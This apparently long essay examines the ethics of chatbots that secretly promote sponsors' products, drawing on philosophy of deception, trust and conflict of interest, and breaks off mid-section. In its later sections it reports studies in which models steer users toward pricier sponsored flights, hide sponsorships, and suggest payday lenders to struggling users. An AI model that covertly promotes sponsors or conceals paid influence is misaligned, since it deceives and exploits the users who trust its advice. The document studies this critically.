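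John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) divides robotic deception into three kinds. *External state deception* is about the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need. In *superficial state deception*, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Critics put robots that cry or express concern for their users in this category. In *hidden state deception*, the robot's signals conceal a capacity or inner state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording.

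Covert promotion fits best under hidden state deception, because the deployer has given the bot a selling function and the friendly advice conceals it. The payment matters to Dana because of what it does to the bot's advice, although one could argue for external state deception on the grounds that the payment is an arrangement between two companies and so lies outside the bot. Dana is talking to the whole product, so the bot has a selling function even if the language model has none and separate software inserts the brand names afterwards.

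Danaher doesn't think that signals like "I love these" are usually deceptive, although they look like superficial state deception. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another's inner states, including whether a partner's love is real. So people are entitled to treat a robot's apparent feelings as genuine if its behaviour is consistent and complete enough. Many people will find this view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, hard to accept. But even by its generous standard, a sponsored bot that says it loves one brand of shoe until the contract runs out, then switches to whichever brand pays next, isn't behaving consistently like someone with a taste in shoes.

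Danaher also suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play writes love letters for the better-looking Christian, so that Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. When Sam is a secretly paid bot, its signals serve the motives of the deployer and the shoe company, and Dana doesn't know that the shoe company is involved.

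In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tried out Danaher's categories on 498 people. Each participant read one of three stories, rated how deceptive the robot was and how much they approved of its behaviour, and said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive.

| Kind of deception | Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to +100) | Named someone besides the robot |
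|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who is dead, will be home soon. | 62.4 | +22.7 | About a fifth |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot in a rented holiday house films a guest without his or her knowledge. | 78.3 | −74.6 | About four fifths |
| Superficial state | A robot in a shop, which has no feelings, complains that it will be sore tomorrow. | 60.4 | −39.3 | About a quarter |

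The ratings are only a rough guide to covert promotion, because none of the robots was promoting anything. Comforting a confused widow and filming a holidaymaker also differ in much more than the kind of deception, and people may have disliked the filming mainly as an invasion of privacy. The last column is more useful. In the filming story, once participants knew what the robot was concealing, 111 of the 161 looked for the person who benefited and named the owner or manager of the house as a deceiver.

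### Can a program deceive anyone?

One objection to the whole argument is that a bot has no beliefs or intentions. If so, it can't say what it believes to be false or intend to mislead anyone, and talk of deception is just a figure of speech.

Ordinary usage is less strict than this. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. In some versions the manager was in her office, and in others she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was true by accident.

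When the statement was false, 92 percent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 percent said the human had lied and 64 percent said the robot had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In every version, roughly three quarters or more thought that Ken had intended to deceive the guest, although in the accidentally true version they were more likely to think this of the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

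These results support calling a sponsored chatbot a liar less strongly than they first appear to. The story said that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, and that the robot version of Ken could make its own decisions. People who accept all that may say the robot lied, but still hesitate to say the same of a chatbot following a sponsor's instruction. Ken also said something he believed to be false, while Sam makes only true claims. People also don't always hold machines and humans to the same standard. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of a later research project, reports that Kneer and a colleague, Viehoff, found in 2025 that people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to choose the fair option in a hard trade-off, even if that somewhat reduced the overall benefit.

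The equal blame worries Kneer because people who blame the robot may blame the humans behind it too little. He mentions deceptive marketing as one place where this could happen. He says he and his colleague Stuart found such an effect in other experiments.

The better reply to the objection is that the deployer is the deceiver, so it doesn't matter whether the bot has a mind. Mahon notes that a person can lie to other people through something that isn't a person, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A person can also lie to a general audience, as in a television commercial. People can mislead others in the same ways. The deployer can mislead Dana without having heard of her or written the sentence she reads. If a shop owner tells a new salesman to praise the sponsor's shoes and keep quiet about the commission, the owner is responsible for misleading the customers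 even though the salesman picks his own words.

Recent work on whether chatbots can make assertions is mostly compatible with this reply. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that to assert something, an entity must produce output whose function is to describe the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think some language models may meet the first condition but fail the second. They add that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. On that account, the deployer would be making the assertion when Sam recommends the shoes.

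Guido Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this moves the responsibility too quickly. He argues that people can't make sense of talking with a chatbot unless they attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. Dana would presumably want to say "but you told me they were good" to Sam, and Sam can't answer for it as a friend could. That loss is real and partly explains why the bot case feels odd, but it affects whom Dana can hold to account within the conversation, not how much the deployer concealed.

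In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) suggests that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that users treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. A deployer might welcome this view, since writing fiction isn't lying. But Mallory also holds that people can gain knowledge of the real world through the make-believe, and if they can learn from it, they can presumably be misled by it. Mahon makes a similar point about the theatre, where an actor could use his lines to make the audience believe something false about his own health. Even if Sam's enthusiasm is make-believe, users could still be misled about the shoes and the payment, which are real.

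*Chatting with Bots* rejects both the proxy view and fictionalism and classes chatbot output as "proto-assertion", which falls short of full assertion. Neri Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine output fits some conceptions of assertion better than others, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. If he is right, it would be unwise to judge covert promotion by whether chatbots can "assert" things.

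Courts have been less hesitant to hold the company responsible. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees a possible trend, based on a German and a Canadian decision, towards making companies strictly liable for what chatbots state on the companies' own websites. Neither decision came from a high-level court, and the German case is under appeal. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The two decisions are about statements, so they don't settle who is responsible when a chatbot misleads by leaving something out.

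The reply that blames the deployer is weakest when nobody asked for the concealment. Suppose a deployer trains a bot to increase sales, and the bot learns by itself that recommendations work better when they sound spontaneous. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) offers a definition of deception for such cases that doesn't require beliefs or intentions. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if its meaning is false and the sender benefits when the receiver acts on that meaning. The paper applies this to language models by looking for output that communicates the opposite of what the model's data or prompt contains, and that would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting user acted on it.

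Sam's tip arguably fits the general definition of deception, if it implies that nobody paid for it. A test that only compared Sam's sentences with the facts about the shoes would still miss this. The deployer may have deceived nobody when the bot first learned to give such tips. But once the deployer has read the transcripts and left the bot running, it is at least allowing users to keep a false belief that it profits from.

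### Does everyone already know?

The other objection is that Dana should have known better. A company made Sam, and companies want money.

Mahon reports a bargaining example from the philosopher Thomas Carson that shows how this could work as a defence. Two hardened negotiators routinely misstate the highest price they would pay. Each knows that the other does this, and each knows that the other knows. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he isn't vouching for its truth, so in Carson's view he isn't lying. If users and deployers had the same understanding about friendly bots, a recommendation would no longer convey that nobody had paid for it, and the argument's first premise would be false.

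Users probably don't realise that the chatbot's advice is paid for. They know that a company runs the bot, but it could be making its money from subscriptions or labelled adverts. Labels may even strengthen the false belief, because someone used to seeing marked adverts in ChatGPT has a reason to assume that unmarked advice is unpaid. There is little direct evidence about what users believe here. Experiments on how often people notice promotion don't quite provide it, because a person can notice that a bot keeps praising one brand without suspecting that anyone paid for it.

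Some users will suspect a payment anyway. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed to count, so a user who is certain that a recommendation is paid for has not been deceived, though the deployer may have tried to deceive them. Users will probably more often have a vague idea that some of the bot's recommendations could be paid for, without knowing which.

That sort of suspicion doesn't give the deployer permission. Most used-car buyers know that some dealers wind back the mileage, but their knowing doesn't excuse a dealer who does it. Poker players do accept being bluffed when they join a game whose rules allow it, but Dana sat down to talk about her day. Her suspicion would also spoil Sam's honest tips for her, as happened to Jason Desjardins's friend.

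A deployer that believes its users know about the payments can test this by considering how its bot would answer if Dana asked, "Is anyone paying you to recommend these?" If Dana already knew, the deployer would lose nothing by having the bot truthfully say yes. If the deployer has told the bot to say no, that answer is a lie by the deployer on the traditional definition. If the bot replies that it only suggests things people like, it is doing what Mary did when John asked about Valentino. The bot might also say no because its instructions named the brand but didn't mention the payments, in which case the deployer has made a false answer likely.

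## Trust and betrayal when the friend is a machine

A comparison website that hid its commissions would deceive Dana just as a secretly paid friend would. But the friend would probably also hurt her, because she would feel betrayed. Many people think she would have no good reason to feel betrayed by a bot with a hidden sponsor, since a program was never her friend. If they are right, it makes a large moral difference whether the promoter is a person or a machine.

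### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, and it leaves the truster open to harm if that goodwill ends. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill.

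People often rely on someone and trust them at the same time. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to make him guard against poisoned food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while this doesn't reduce his profits. Baier gives advertisers as one example of people who depend on how others react without trusting them. The shoe company depends on Dana in this way.

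Baier also describes trust as letting someone else look after something one cares about. That person usually has some discretion, because nobody can list in advance everything that might come up. A babysitter who uses her discretion to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, however kindly she meant it. Dana trusts Sam with a small matter, what to suggest for her sore feet, and doesn't say which brands to consider or what to leave out. A secret sponsor can take advantage of that discretion without Sam breaking any explicit promise.

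### The extra credit that friends get

Friends often believe the best of each other on weaker evidence than they would accept about a stranger. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller have argued that this is part of being a good friend. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) retells an example of Keller's in which Eric is about to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where most of the poetry is poor. Eric would expect a stranger's poems to be bad too, but Keller thinks that, as Rebecca's friend, he shouldn't assume this about hers and should listen for their strengths. Stroud's example is a report that a friend slept with someone and then never returned that person's calls. A good friend would question the story harder than an outsider would and look for a kinder explanation.

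Both examples are about what people believe of their friends, not whether they take their friends' advice. In *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt*, Faulkner (2018) applies the idea to a friend's word. He imagines a friend who says she is innocent of a murder when the evidence points to her guilt. One can still believe her, whereas someone with equally strong evidence that an instrument was broken would have to reject its readings.

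Recommending running shoes is a much smaller matter, but Dana may still have reason to doubt the tip. Suppose Sam has praised the same brand twice this month. If a shop assistant did this, Dana might suspect a commission. With a friend, she is more likely to put it down to enthusiasm. Stroud and Keller would expect her to be generous when forming this kind of belief about Sam's motives.

The shoe company is paying for Dana's willingness to read Sam's enthusiasm charitably. She would have been more sceptical of the same true claims in a banner advert. The company also has a reason to keep the commission secret, because once Dana knows about it, she has less reason to be charitable.

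*Friendship and Epistemic Norms* argues that good friends need not be biased. Eric may just notice different things in Rebecca's poem, much as a whisky drinker and a beer drinker notice different bottles in the same pub, and both can form accurate beliefs about what they see. The article also criticises psychological studies, cited by Stroud, that seemed to show people holding flattering illusions about their partners. The researchers compared each person's rating of a partner with the partner's self-rating, so anyone who rightly thought well of an unconfident partner would have seemed deluded.

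These are good objections to Stroud and Keller, but a sponsor can profit even if friends aren't biased. Perhaps Dana trusts Sam more only because Sam has long given honest advice. The shoe company would then be exploiting a reputation that Sam earned by being independent. Hawley (2014), in *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*, adds that people can reasonably trust different friends to different degrees and about different things. Dana might ignore Sam's opinions on cars and still take Sam's word on shoes.

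### No friend, no betrayal

A defender of the secretly paid bot can accept all of this about human friends and argue as follows:

1. Betrayal requires a relationship of mutual goodwill.
2. A bot has no goodwill towards anyone.
3. So Dana and the bot never had such a relationship.
4. So the hidden payment doesn't betray her.

Dana would then be in the position of Kant's neighbours. She might have bought the wrong shoes and have a complaint about advertising, but she would have no good reason to feel hurt.

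Traditional accounts of friendship support the second premise. Aristotle distinguished friendships of usefulness or pleasure from a fuller kind, in which each friend wishes the other well for the other's own sake. The contemporary philosopher Bennett Helm names mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity as the main themes in accounts of friendship. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, hold that friends care about each other for each other's sake, recognise and welcome this, and share some of their lives. They contrast this care with the attitude of a heartless vet, who treats animals well but would harm them just as readily if that paid better. If Dana found out that a human friend regarded her this way, she would stop thinking of that person as a friend. A bot doesn't care about her either, and unlike the vet, it doesn't want money.

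Some defenders of robot friendship, including Kate Darling and Nancy Jecker, accept that robots don't care about people but reply that people can care about things that don't care back. Lott and Hasselberger answer that Dana can't sensibly be a friend to the bot either. A camel has needs of its own, so things can go well or badly for it whatever people use it for, whereas a car's condition is good or bad only by the standard of what people want from cars. Looking after a stapler for its own sake makes no sense, and they think the same is true of a chatbot. They add that Sven Nyholm's overview of human-robot relationships considers whether robots can be friends to us, but not whether we can be friends to them.

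Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that the critics are wrong even by the demanding Aristotelian standard. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* explains that he relies partly on the argument from consistent behaviour that he also uses to defend robots' apparent feelings. But inferring friendly feelings from friendly behaviour is safer with humans, because people know from their own experience that the two often go together. A company can train a program to act friendly whether or not it feels anything.

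The second premise is therefore probably true of today's chatbots, but it is awkward for deployers to rely on. Replika's maker has promoted it as an "AI companion who cares". Christopher Register describes Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and sends text messages. Its website told customers that its makers had given it "free will" to decide when to get in touch. A company that sells a companion this way can't easily defend hiding a sponsor by saying nobody should have thought the companion cared.

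The first premise is weaker. If betrayal required goodwill on both sides, a man who befriends a widow purely to get her savings couldn't betray her, but most people would say that he did. Baier's account of trust doesn't require mutual goodwill either. She even allows that people can be trusted without knowing it. Aristotle thought that the victim of a pretended friend had a better complaint than the victim of a coin forger, because friendship is worth more than money. The philosopher Alexis Elder has applied this comparison to sociable robots.

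The defender could fall back on a narrower premise, that only someone capable of loyalty can betray. The man who deceived the widow could have been loyal to her, but a bot couldn't have been. This seems right, and it means that the bot itself has betrayed nobody, but it doesn't excuse the company that built the bot and took the sponsor's money.

Some users may want only a pleasant or useful companion. Danaher, in an article published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, points out that a tennis partner could lie about his job, family and education and still be enjoyable to play with. A bot could also be good company without being sincere. But if a racket maker were secretly paying the tennis partner to recommend its rackets, the other player would have reason to mind, even if they never met off the court. A hidden sponsor can therefore matter even in a friendship that falls well short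 of Aristotle's ideal.

### Whom Dana was trusting

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), note that every relationship between a person and a machine includes a third party, the machine's developer. Replika's users found this out when its maker removed some of the companions' features. Some felt that they had lost their best friend, and one comment compared the change to a partner having had a lobotomy. They had relied on the company for something they cared about, even if they had mostly thought about the companion.

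The deployer is like someone who forges a friend's letters. Suppose Dana writes to a friend abroad, and a shoe company's employee intercepts the letters and answers them in the friend's name. His replies are kind and occasionally praise the company's shoes. The forger has wronged Dana by using her trust in the friend, even though the friend hasn't betrayed her. The deployer also invented the friend, so in one respect it has gone further than the forger.

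"Fraud" may describe what the forger did better than "betrayal", because Dana didn't know he existed and so never trusted him. The deployer can't use this excuse as easily. Dana knows that a company runs Sam, and the company invited her trust by giving Sam a name, a memory and a habit of asking about her day. Baier suggests that a person should have some chance to accept another's trust or to warn that it is unwelcome, and the deployer had that chance but kept encouraging Dana's trust.

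Still, Dana probably trusts the company more like a decent shopkeeper than a friend. She expects it to want her money, but not to sell a place in her conversations without telling her. If it does, it betrays this limited trust and exploits her greater trust in Sam.

Dana can really trust Sam even if Sam feels no affection for her. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 65 percent of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35 percent believed it can have them. Some people evidently think a machine can understand what matters to them without caring about it. Dana may be one of them and still have told Sam things she has told nobody else, and followed its advice. Doing so made her vulnerable, whether or not Sam can care about her.

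Baier's test for whether a relationship of trust is morally decent is whether each person could learn what the other is relying on without this undermining the trust. People who rely on each other's love can usually say so safely. But if one person relies on the other's ignorance, saying so helps to remove that ignorance.

The secretly paid Sam fails this test, whether human or bot, because the sponsor and its partner are counting on Dana not to know about the payment. The unpaid human passes, and so does the openly paid one if Dana understands the arrangement. The unpaid bot and the openly paid bot pass if Dana enjoys the conversations while knowing that Sam feels nothing. But if the deployer is counting on her to believe that Sam is fond of her, they may fail even without a hidden payment. Baier admits that her test covers only two people at a time, so it is a rough guide to a relationship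 that involves a user, a deployer and a sponsor.

The bot case may also be worse than the human one in some ways. A human Sam who secretly takes the shoe company's money may still like Dana, worry about her feet and feel guilty. When she finds out, part of the friendship may survive, and Sam can apologise sincerely. If Sam is a bot, Dana has no such friend when she finds out about the sponsor, and at most someone at the company can apologise.

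But the human Sam owed Dana a friend's loyalty and chose the money. Matthews and Kennett worry that paid promotion corrupts both the friendship and the promoter, and this worry also applies only to the human. The human Sam's personal betrayal therefore seems more serious, and Dana has less to repair after the bot's promotion.

### Services that seem like friends

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people will mistake AI systems for friends when the systems are really services. He separates interpersonal trust, which is about a friend's character and intentions, from social trust, which is about reliable and predictable behaviour. Someone who asks a friend to take a package across town trusts the friend as a person, while someone who pays the post office to do it trusts the post office as a system. Schneier's social trust is close to Baier's reliance.

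Schneier thinks that people already confuse the two when they deal with companies, which encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects AI to make the confusion worse because people will talk to it in ordinary language and let it learn a great deal about them. People also tend to assume that a thing's inner workings match its outward appearance, which works fairly well with other people. A chatbot talks like a person, but Schneier compares its workings to those of a company. He stresses that the human manner is a design choice, and that companies could make their assistants seem more like search engines.

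Schneier calls internet services "double agents" because they appear to work for their users while secretly working for their owners. He expects the same of AI, and asks whether a chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel had paid the AI company a kickback. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and cites surveys suggesting that a significant share of them rely on it for emotional support, mental health questions or relationship advice. ChatGPT's adverts are labelled, unlike secret kickbacks, but its owner has more reason to let advertising mix with personal advice now that the same product offers both.

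People can have complaints against services as well as friends, as the driver with the sponsored satnav would. Schneier's distinction could suggest that Dana was mistaken to treat Sam as a friend, and realising that Sam is a service might make her feel less hurt, but she would still have reason to be angry. Schneier wants the law to require the companies behind AI assistants to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must.

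Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, describes a similar problem called the "fake friend dilemma", which arises when users think a conversational agent is acting in their best interest while it has other goals. To illustrate it, Erickson prompted ChatGPT to answer a fictional user with symptoms of depression. One reply included a "refreshing Pepsi" in its advice on feeling better. Others suggested the antidepressant Lexapro and, in the most extreme example, Grey Goose vodka. Erickson designed the prompts to produce these replies, so they show what a sponsored chatbot could say, but not how ChatGPT normally behaves or whether real users would trust the advice.

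In another of Erickson's examples, the chatbot mentions Pepsi because it is the user's favourite soft drink. A friend who remembered this would seem thoughtful, and the chatbot's reminder would seem just as thoughtful if Pepsi had paid for it. This is a more realistic worry than the vodka example because the suggestion is harmless enough to pass unnoticed.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a problem that arises when users think a chatbot is on their side, even if they don't think it likes them. Someone who uses it as a search engine might believe this too. Erickson applies the idea to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance as well as covert advertising. An emotional bond can still add to the danger. The American advocacy group CDT (2026) is especially concerned about opaque advertising when users have formed an emotional connection with a chatbot or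 mistakenly trust it to be neutral.

### Paying for friendly company

People can enjoy a friendly service without mistaking it for an ordinary friendship. Dana may have gone to the same hairdresser for ten years. They ask about each other's children, and she looks forward to her appointments. She also pays at the end, and neither finds this strange. Marketing scholars, following Linda Price and Eric Arnould, call such relationships commercial friendships. A deployer could say that its users have a similar understanding with a friendly bot, and that telling them they have been betrayed is condescending.

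Some evidence suggests that users keep the difference in mind. People interviewed for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) consistently saw conversational agents as tools and assistants. One found it strange to be "sort of becoming a friend" with something that would also take orders. Chatbots have become much better company since then, but participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) still commonly thought of them as sophisticated search engines. They were often wary of secretly sponsored links, as they had learned to be elsewhere online.

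Even a devoted user can remember that the companion is a product. Lott and Hasselberger quote a testimonial from Replika's website in which John Tattersal says that he loves his Replika "like she was human". He also calls it the best conversational chatbot "money can buy", so he seems to have remembered that he was dealing with a business. The company had a reason to display his praise, however, and he may not be typical.

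This argument supports charging for a friendly bot but does little to justify hiding a sponsor. Dana knows that she is paying her hairdresser for a haircut. If the hairdresser recommends a shampoo from the shelf by the till, Dana can see that the salon sells it. Suppose instead that a hotel chain secretly pays the hairdresser to recommend its hotels whenever clients mention their holidays. Dana would have good reason to object, and might mind more because they had known each other for ten years. That users watch for hidden sponsorship doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Their caution about links may not help them much when the promotion is a passing remark from a bot that has just asked about their day.

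The hairdresser may also like Dana. Lott and Hasselberger note that care can be weak, or depend on other conditions, without being fake. If Dana stops coming, the two may never speak again, but the hairdresser could still have been glad to see her each time. Sam's friendliness has no such feeling behind it, so a commercial friendship with a person offers something the bot can't.

### If the bot did care

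If a future bot really cared about Dana, the argument that there was no friend to betray her would fail. A hidden sponsorship might then wrong the bot as well. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* doesn't discuss sponsorship, but it argues that friendship needs a kind of reciprocity that AI can't provide, because AI can't care or have good intentions. If AI systems did acquire these capacities, it argues, they would be slaves to humans, and any friendship they had with humans would be compromised.

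On that view, a deployer that ordered a bot to hide a sponsor would be making it deceive someone it cared about. Unlike BzzAgent's volunteers, the bot might be unable to refuse or to tell Dana the truth. The deployer would be using the bot's affection for her to make money, which would wrong the bot as well as Dana.

A bot's complaints wouldn't be enough to show that anyone had wronged it. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a program that presents itself as a person in great misery so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. When the character sounds wretched, the software is working properly. A company could just as easily build a bot that sounded ashamed of its sponsor.

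## Profit motive and conflict of interest

The shoe company pays the deployer, so the people who want the money never talk to Dana. The chatbot that advises her gains nothing from the deal, even if it sounds ashamed of its sponsor. If Sam were a human secretly paid $50, Sam would both want the money and choose what to tell Dana, and wanting the money might bias the advice without Sam noticing.

Even if a chatbot has no motives, as its deployer might argue, its advice may not be impartial. A slot machine has no motives either, but its owner sets the odds. The user needs to know whose interests shaped the advice. Professional ethics treats this as a conflict of interest, which can exist without greed.

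### What a conflict of interest is

Writing about medicine in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a widely used definition of a conflict of interest. It is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as a doctor's income, tends to have an undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest, such as the patient's welfare. Thompson accepted that doctors earn money, but objected to money having too much weight in their decisions.

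Under the philosopher Michael Davis's more general definition, a person or organisation has a conflict of interest if a relationship requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly.

Both definitions describe a situation, not an action. A surgeon who owns shares in a company that makes artificial hips has a conflict of interest before she meets her first patient, and she still has one even if she always picks the best hip.

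Whether the definitions fit a bot is less obvious. The deployer exercised judgement when it decided what would count in the bot's choice of brand. A sceptic could object that the language model exercises no judgement, and that the deployer exercises none about Dana because it knows nothing of her feet. But an insurer that writes rules for its clerks has exercised judgement about its customers' claims, even though a clerk applies the rules.

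A conflict of interest also requires that the deployer owe Dana good judgement. A drinks machine that stocks one company's drinks has no conflict of interest, because nobody asks it what would be good for them. A company that invites people to talk over their day with its bot has more responsibility. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that this responsibility comes from the design, so a company that builds a system that seems attentive and competent to advise takes on some of an adviser's duties.

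### When the advice is good anyway

If the sponsored shoes are the best ones for Dana, a defender could say that the conflict of interest did no harm, so she has nothing to object to.

Thompson, writing about doctors, argued that outsiders usually can't tell which motives produced a decision. It therefore makes sense to have rules about conflicts of interest that don't depend on proof that someone gave in to temptation. Dana faces the same difficulty a patient does. She asked Sam because she didn't know much about shoes, so she can't easily check the answer.

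Davis adds that advisers who know about their own conflict and keep quiet let people think their judgement is more reliable than it is, even when their advice is right. Similarly, a shop that sells kitchen scales as accurate, knowing that they sometimes stick, has cheated the buyer even if they always show her the correct weight.

Often no single product is best. If five brands of shoes would suit Dana about equally well, a payment might decide which one Sam names. Dana would then lose little or nothing, and she would have little or no reason to complain about the shoes. But the sponsor would have paid to control a choice that she thought Sam was making for her, and the other four brands would have lost a sale for reasons unrelated to their shoes.

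### A friend's commission and a company's revenue

Sam's $50 a month would be a lot of money in the companion business. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 from subscriptions for each hour of use. Ark thought advertising like that on social media could multiply this by five. A user who talked for an hour every day would then bring in about $55 a year instead of $11. The extra $44 would hardly tempt a human friend, but a company with a million such users would earn an extra $44 million a year.

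The company's promotion is also more constant. A human Sam may forget about the shoe company for weeks, or hold back because Dana has enough to worry about, but a deployer's instruction applies in every conversation until someone removes it. The deployer can also measure which wording sells best and use it with everyone.

Affection may restrain a human friend and so somewhat limit what a sponsor can buy. Sam might take money for mentioning shoes but balk at recommending a loan that Dana couldn't repay, because Sam would hate to see her in trouble. Affection doesn't always restrain people, though. Gabriella pitched the sausage to her friends because she liked both them and the sausage.

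A deployer has no affection for Dana, but it wants her to keep using the product. This should discourage advice so bad that she notices, but it protects her less from an overpriced flight if she never compares prices. The deployer's employees may also have scruples, although they don't meet her. In the conversation itself, the closest substitute for affection is the model's training, which leads some models to refuse some promotions.

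### How a payment reaches the bot's words

The simplest way for a deployer to get a chatbot to promote products is to instruct it in the system prompt, a text the model receives before each conversation and the user doesn't normally see. The deployer can name the sponsors there. Anyone who obtained the prompt could read what the deployer had asked for.

A preference for certain products is harder to trace if it was trained into the model. A deployer could reward the model during training for recommendations that led to sales. The preference would then be spread through the model's billions of numerical settings rather than written in an instruction that an investigator could find.

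A deployer can also control which products the bot receives and in what order. If a sponsor's shoes always come first in the list, or are the only ones in it, the bot can recommend the best shoes on the list and still give Dana a biased answer. If Dana asked whether anyone had told the bot to recommend these shoes, it could truthfully say no. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a related practice, paid visibility, in which a system features some sources of information over others for commercial reasons.

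Finally, an advert can sit beside the conversation. *Advertising in AI systems* separates adverts that don't change the system's main answer from "generative" ones, where the system writes its answer using both the user's question and the sponsor's information. An advert of the first kind can become generative if the model can read it.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether drug adverts change chatbots' recommendations in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. The cases came either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advert, with nothing else changed. Across 258,559 responses,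 the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advert and 47.6 percent with it.

The advert's effect varied widely between models. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, reports that it added more than 20 percentage points for each of the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and drug, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

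The advert didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. It mostly shifted the choice among acceptable treatments, as a payment might shift Sam's choice among five decent shoes. So a doctor checking the answers would have found little wrong with them. Only 29.9 percent of the free-text answers examined mentioned the advert, although answers recommending the advertised drug repeated about half of the advert's claims.

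Nobody told these models to favour anything, so a deployer could produce biased advice this way without meaning to. A deployer could also prevent the bias by keeping adverts out of the text the model reads, and companies that carry adverts promise that their answers are independent. The study put a single advert directly into the question and allowed only one question per conversation, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a long, friendly chat.

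### What models do with a sponsor's instruction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction route directly in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They tested 23 models, but not every model in every experiment. The results below come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which they revised in August.

In the main experiment, the model worked as a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. It had two flights to offer a user, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. The user's job and circumstances suggested someone either well off or struggling. The researchers ran each combination 100 times, with and without having the model reason before it answered. Other experiments brought the total number of situations to seven.

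| Situation | What the model might do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a flight | Recommend the dearer, sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast: 83% |
| The user asks to book with an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsored flight anyway | GPT-5.1: 94% |
| The model has brought up the sponsored flight | Describe it more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast: about 95%; Claude 4.5 Opus: 0–4% |
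| The same | Leave out the price | Average: 21% |
| The same | Leave out the sponsorship | Average: 65% |
| The user wants help with a maths problem | Add a plug for a sponsored study service | Grok 4.1 Fast: 47%; GPT-5.1: 0% |
| The user is in serious money trouble | Suggest a sponsored payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus: 0–1%; all others tested: at least 60% |

As far as the researchers could detect, everything the models said about the two flights was true, including any details of price, duration and stops. Sam's tip about the shoes is also true. The models tried to solve the maths problem every time, so none of them withheld help to send the user to a sponsor.

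The most worrying result involves payday loans, which are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap people in debt. The prompt's instruction was to promote the lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have complied without ever mentioning them. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left them out, which shows that a trained model can hold back where an affectionate friend would, but most of the models did not.

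The same Claude model, though careful about harm, left out the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of the cases where it brought up a sponsored flight. Nothing in the published description suggests that the researchers told any model to hide the sponsors, so a deployer may get covert promotion just by naming its sponsors and saying nothing about disclosure.

### Does the model care about the commission?

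Wu and colleagues also tried to separate a model's concern for the user from its concern for the company. They varied the user's wealth and the share of the price that the site would keep, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

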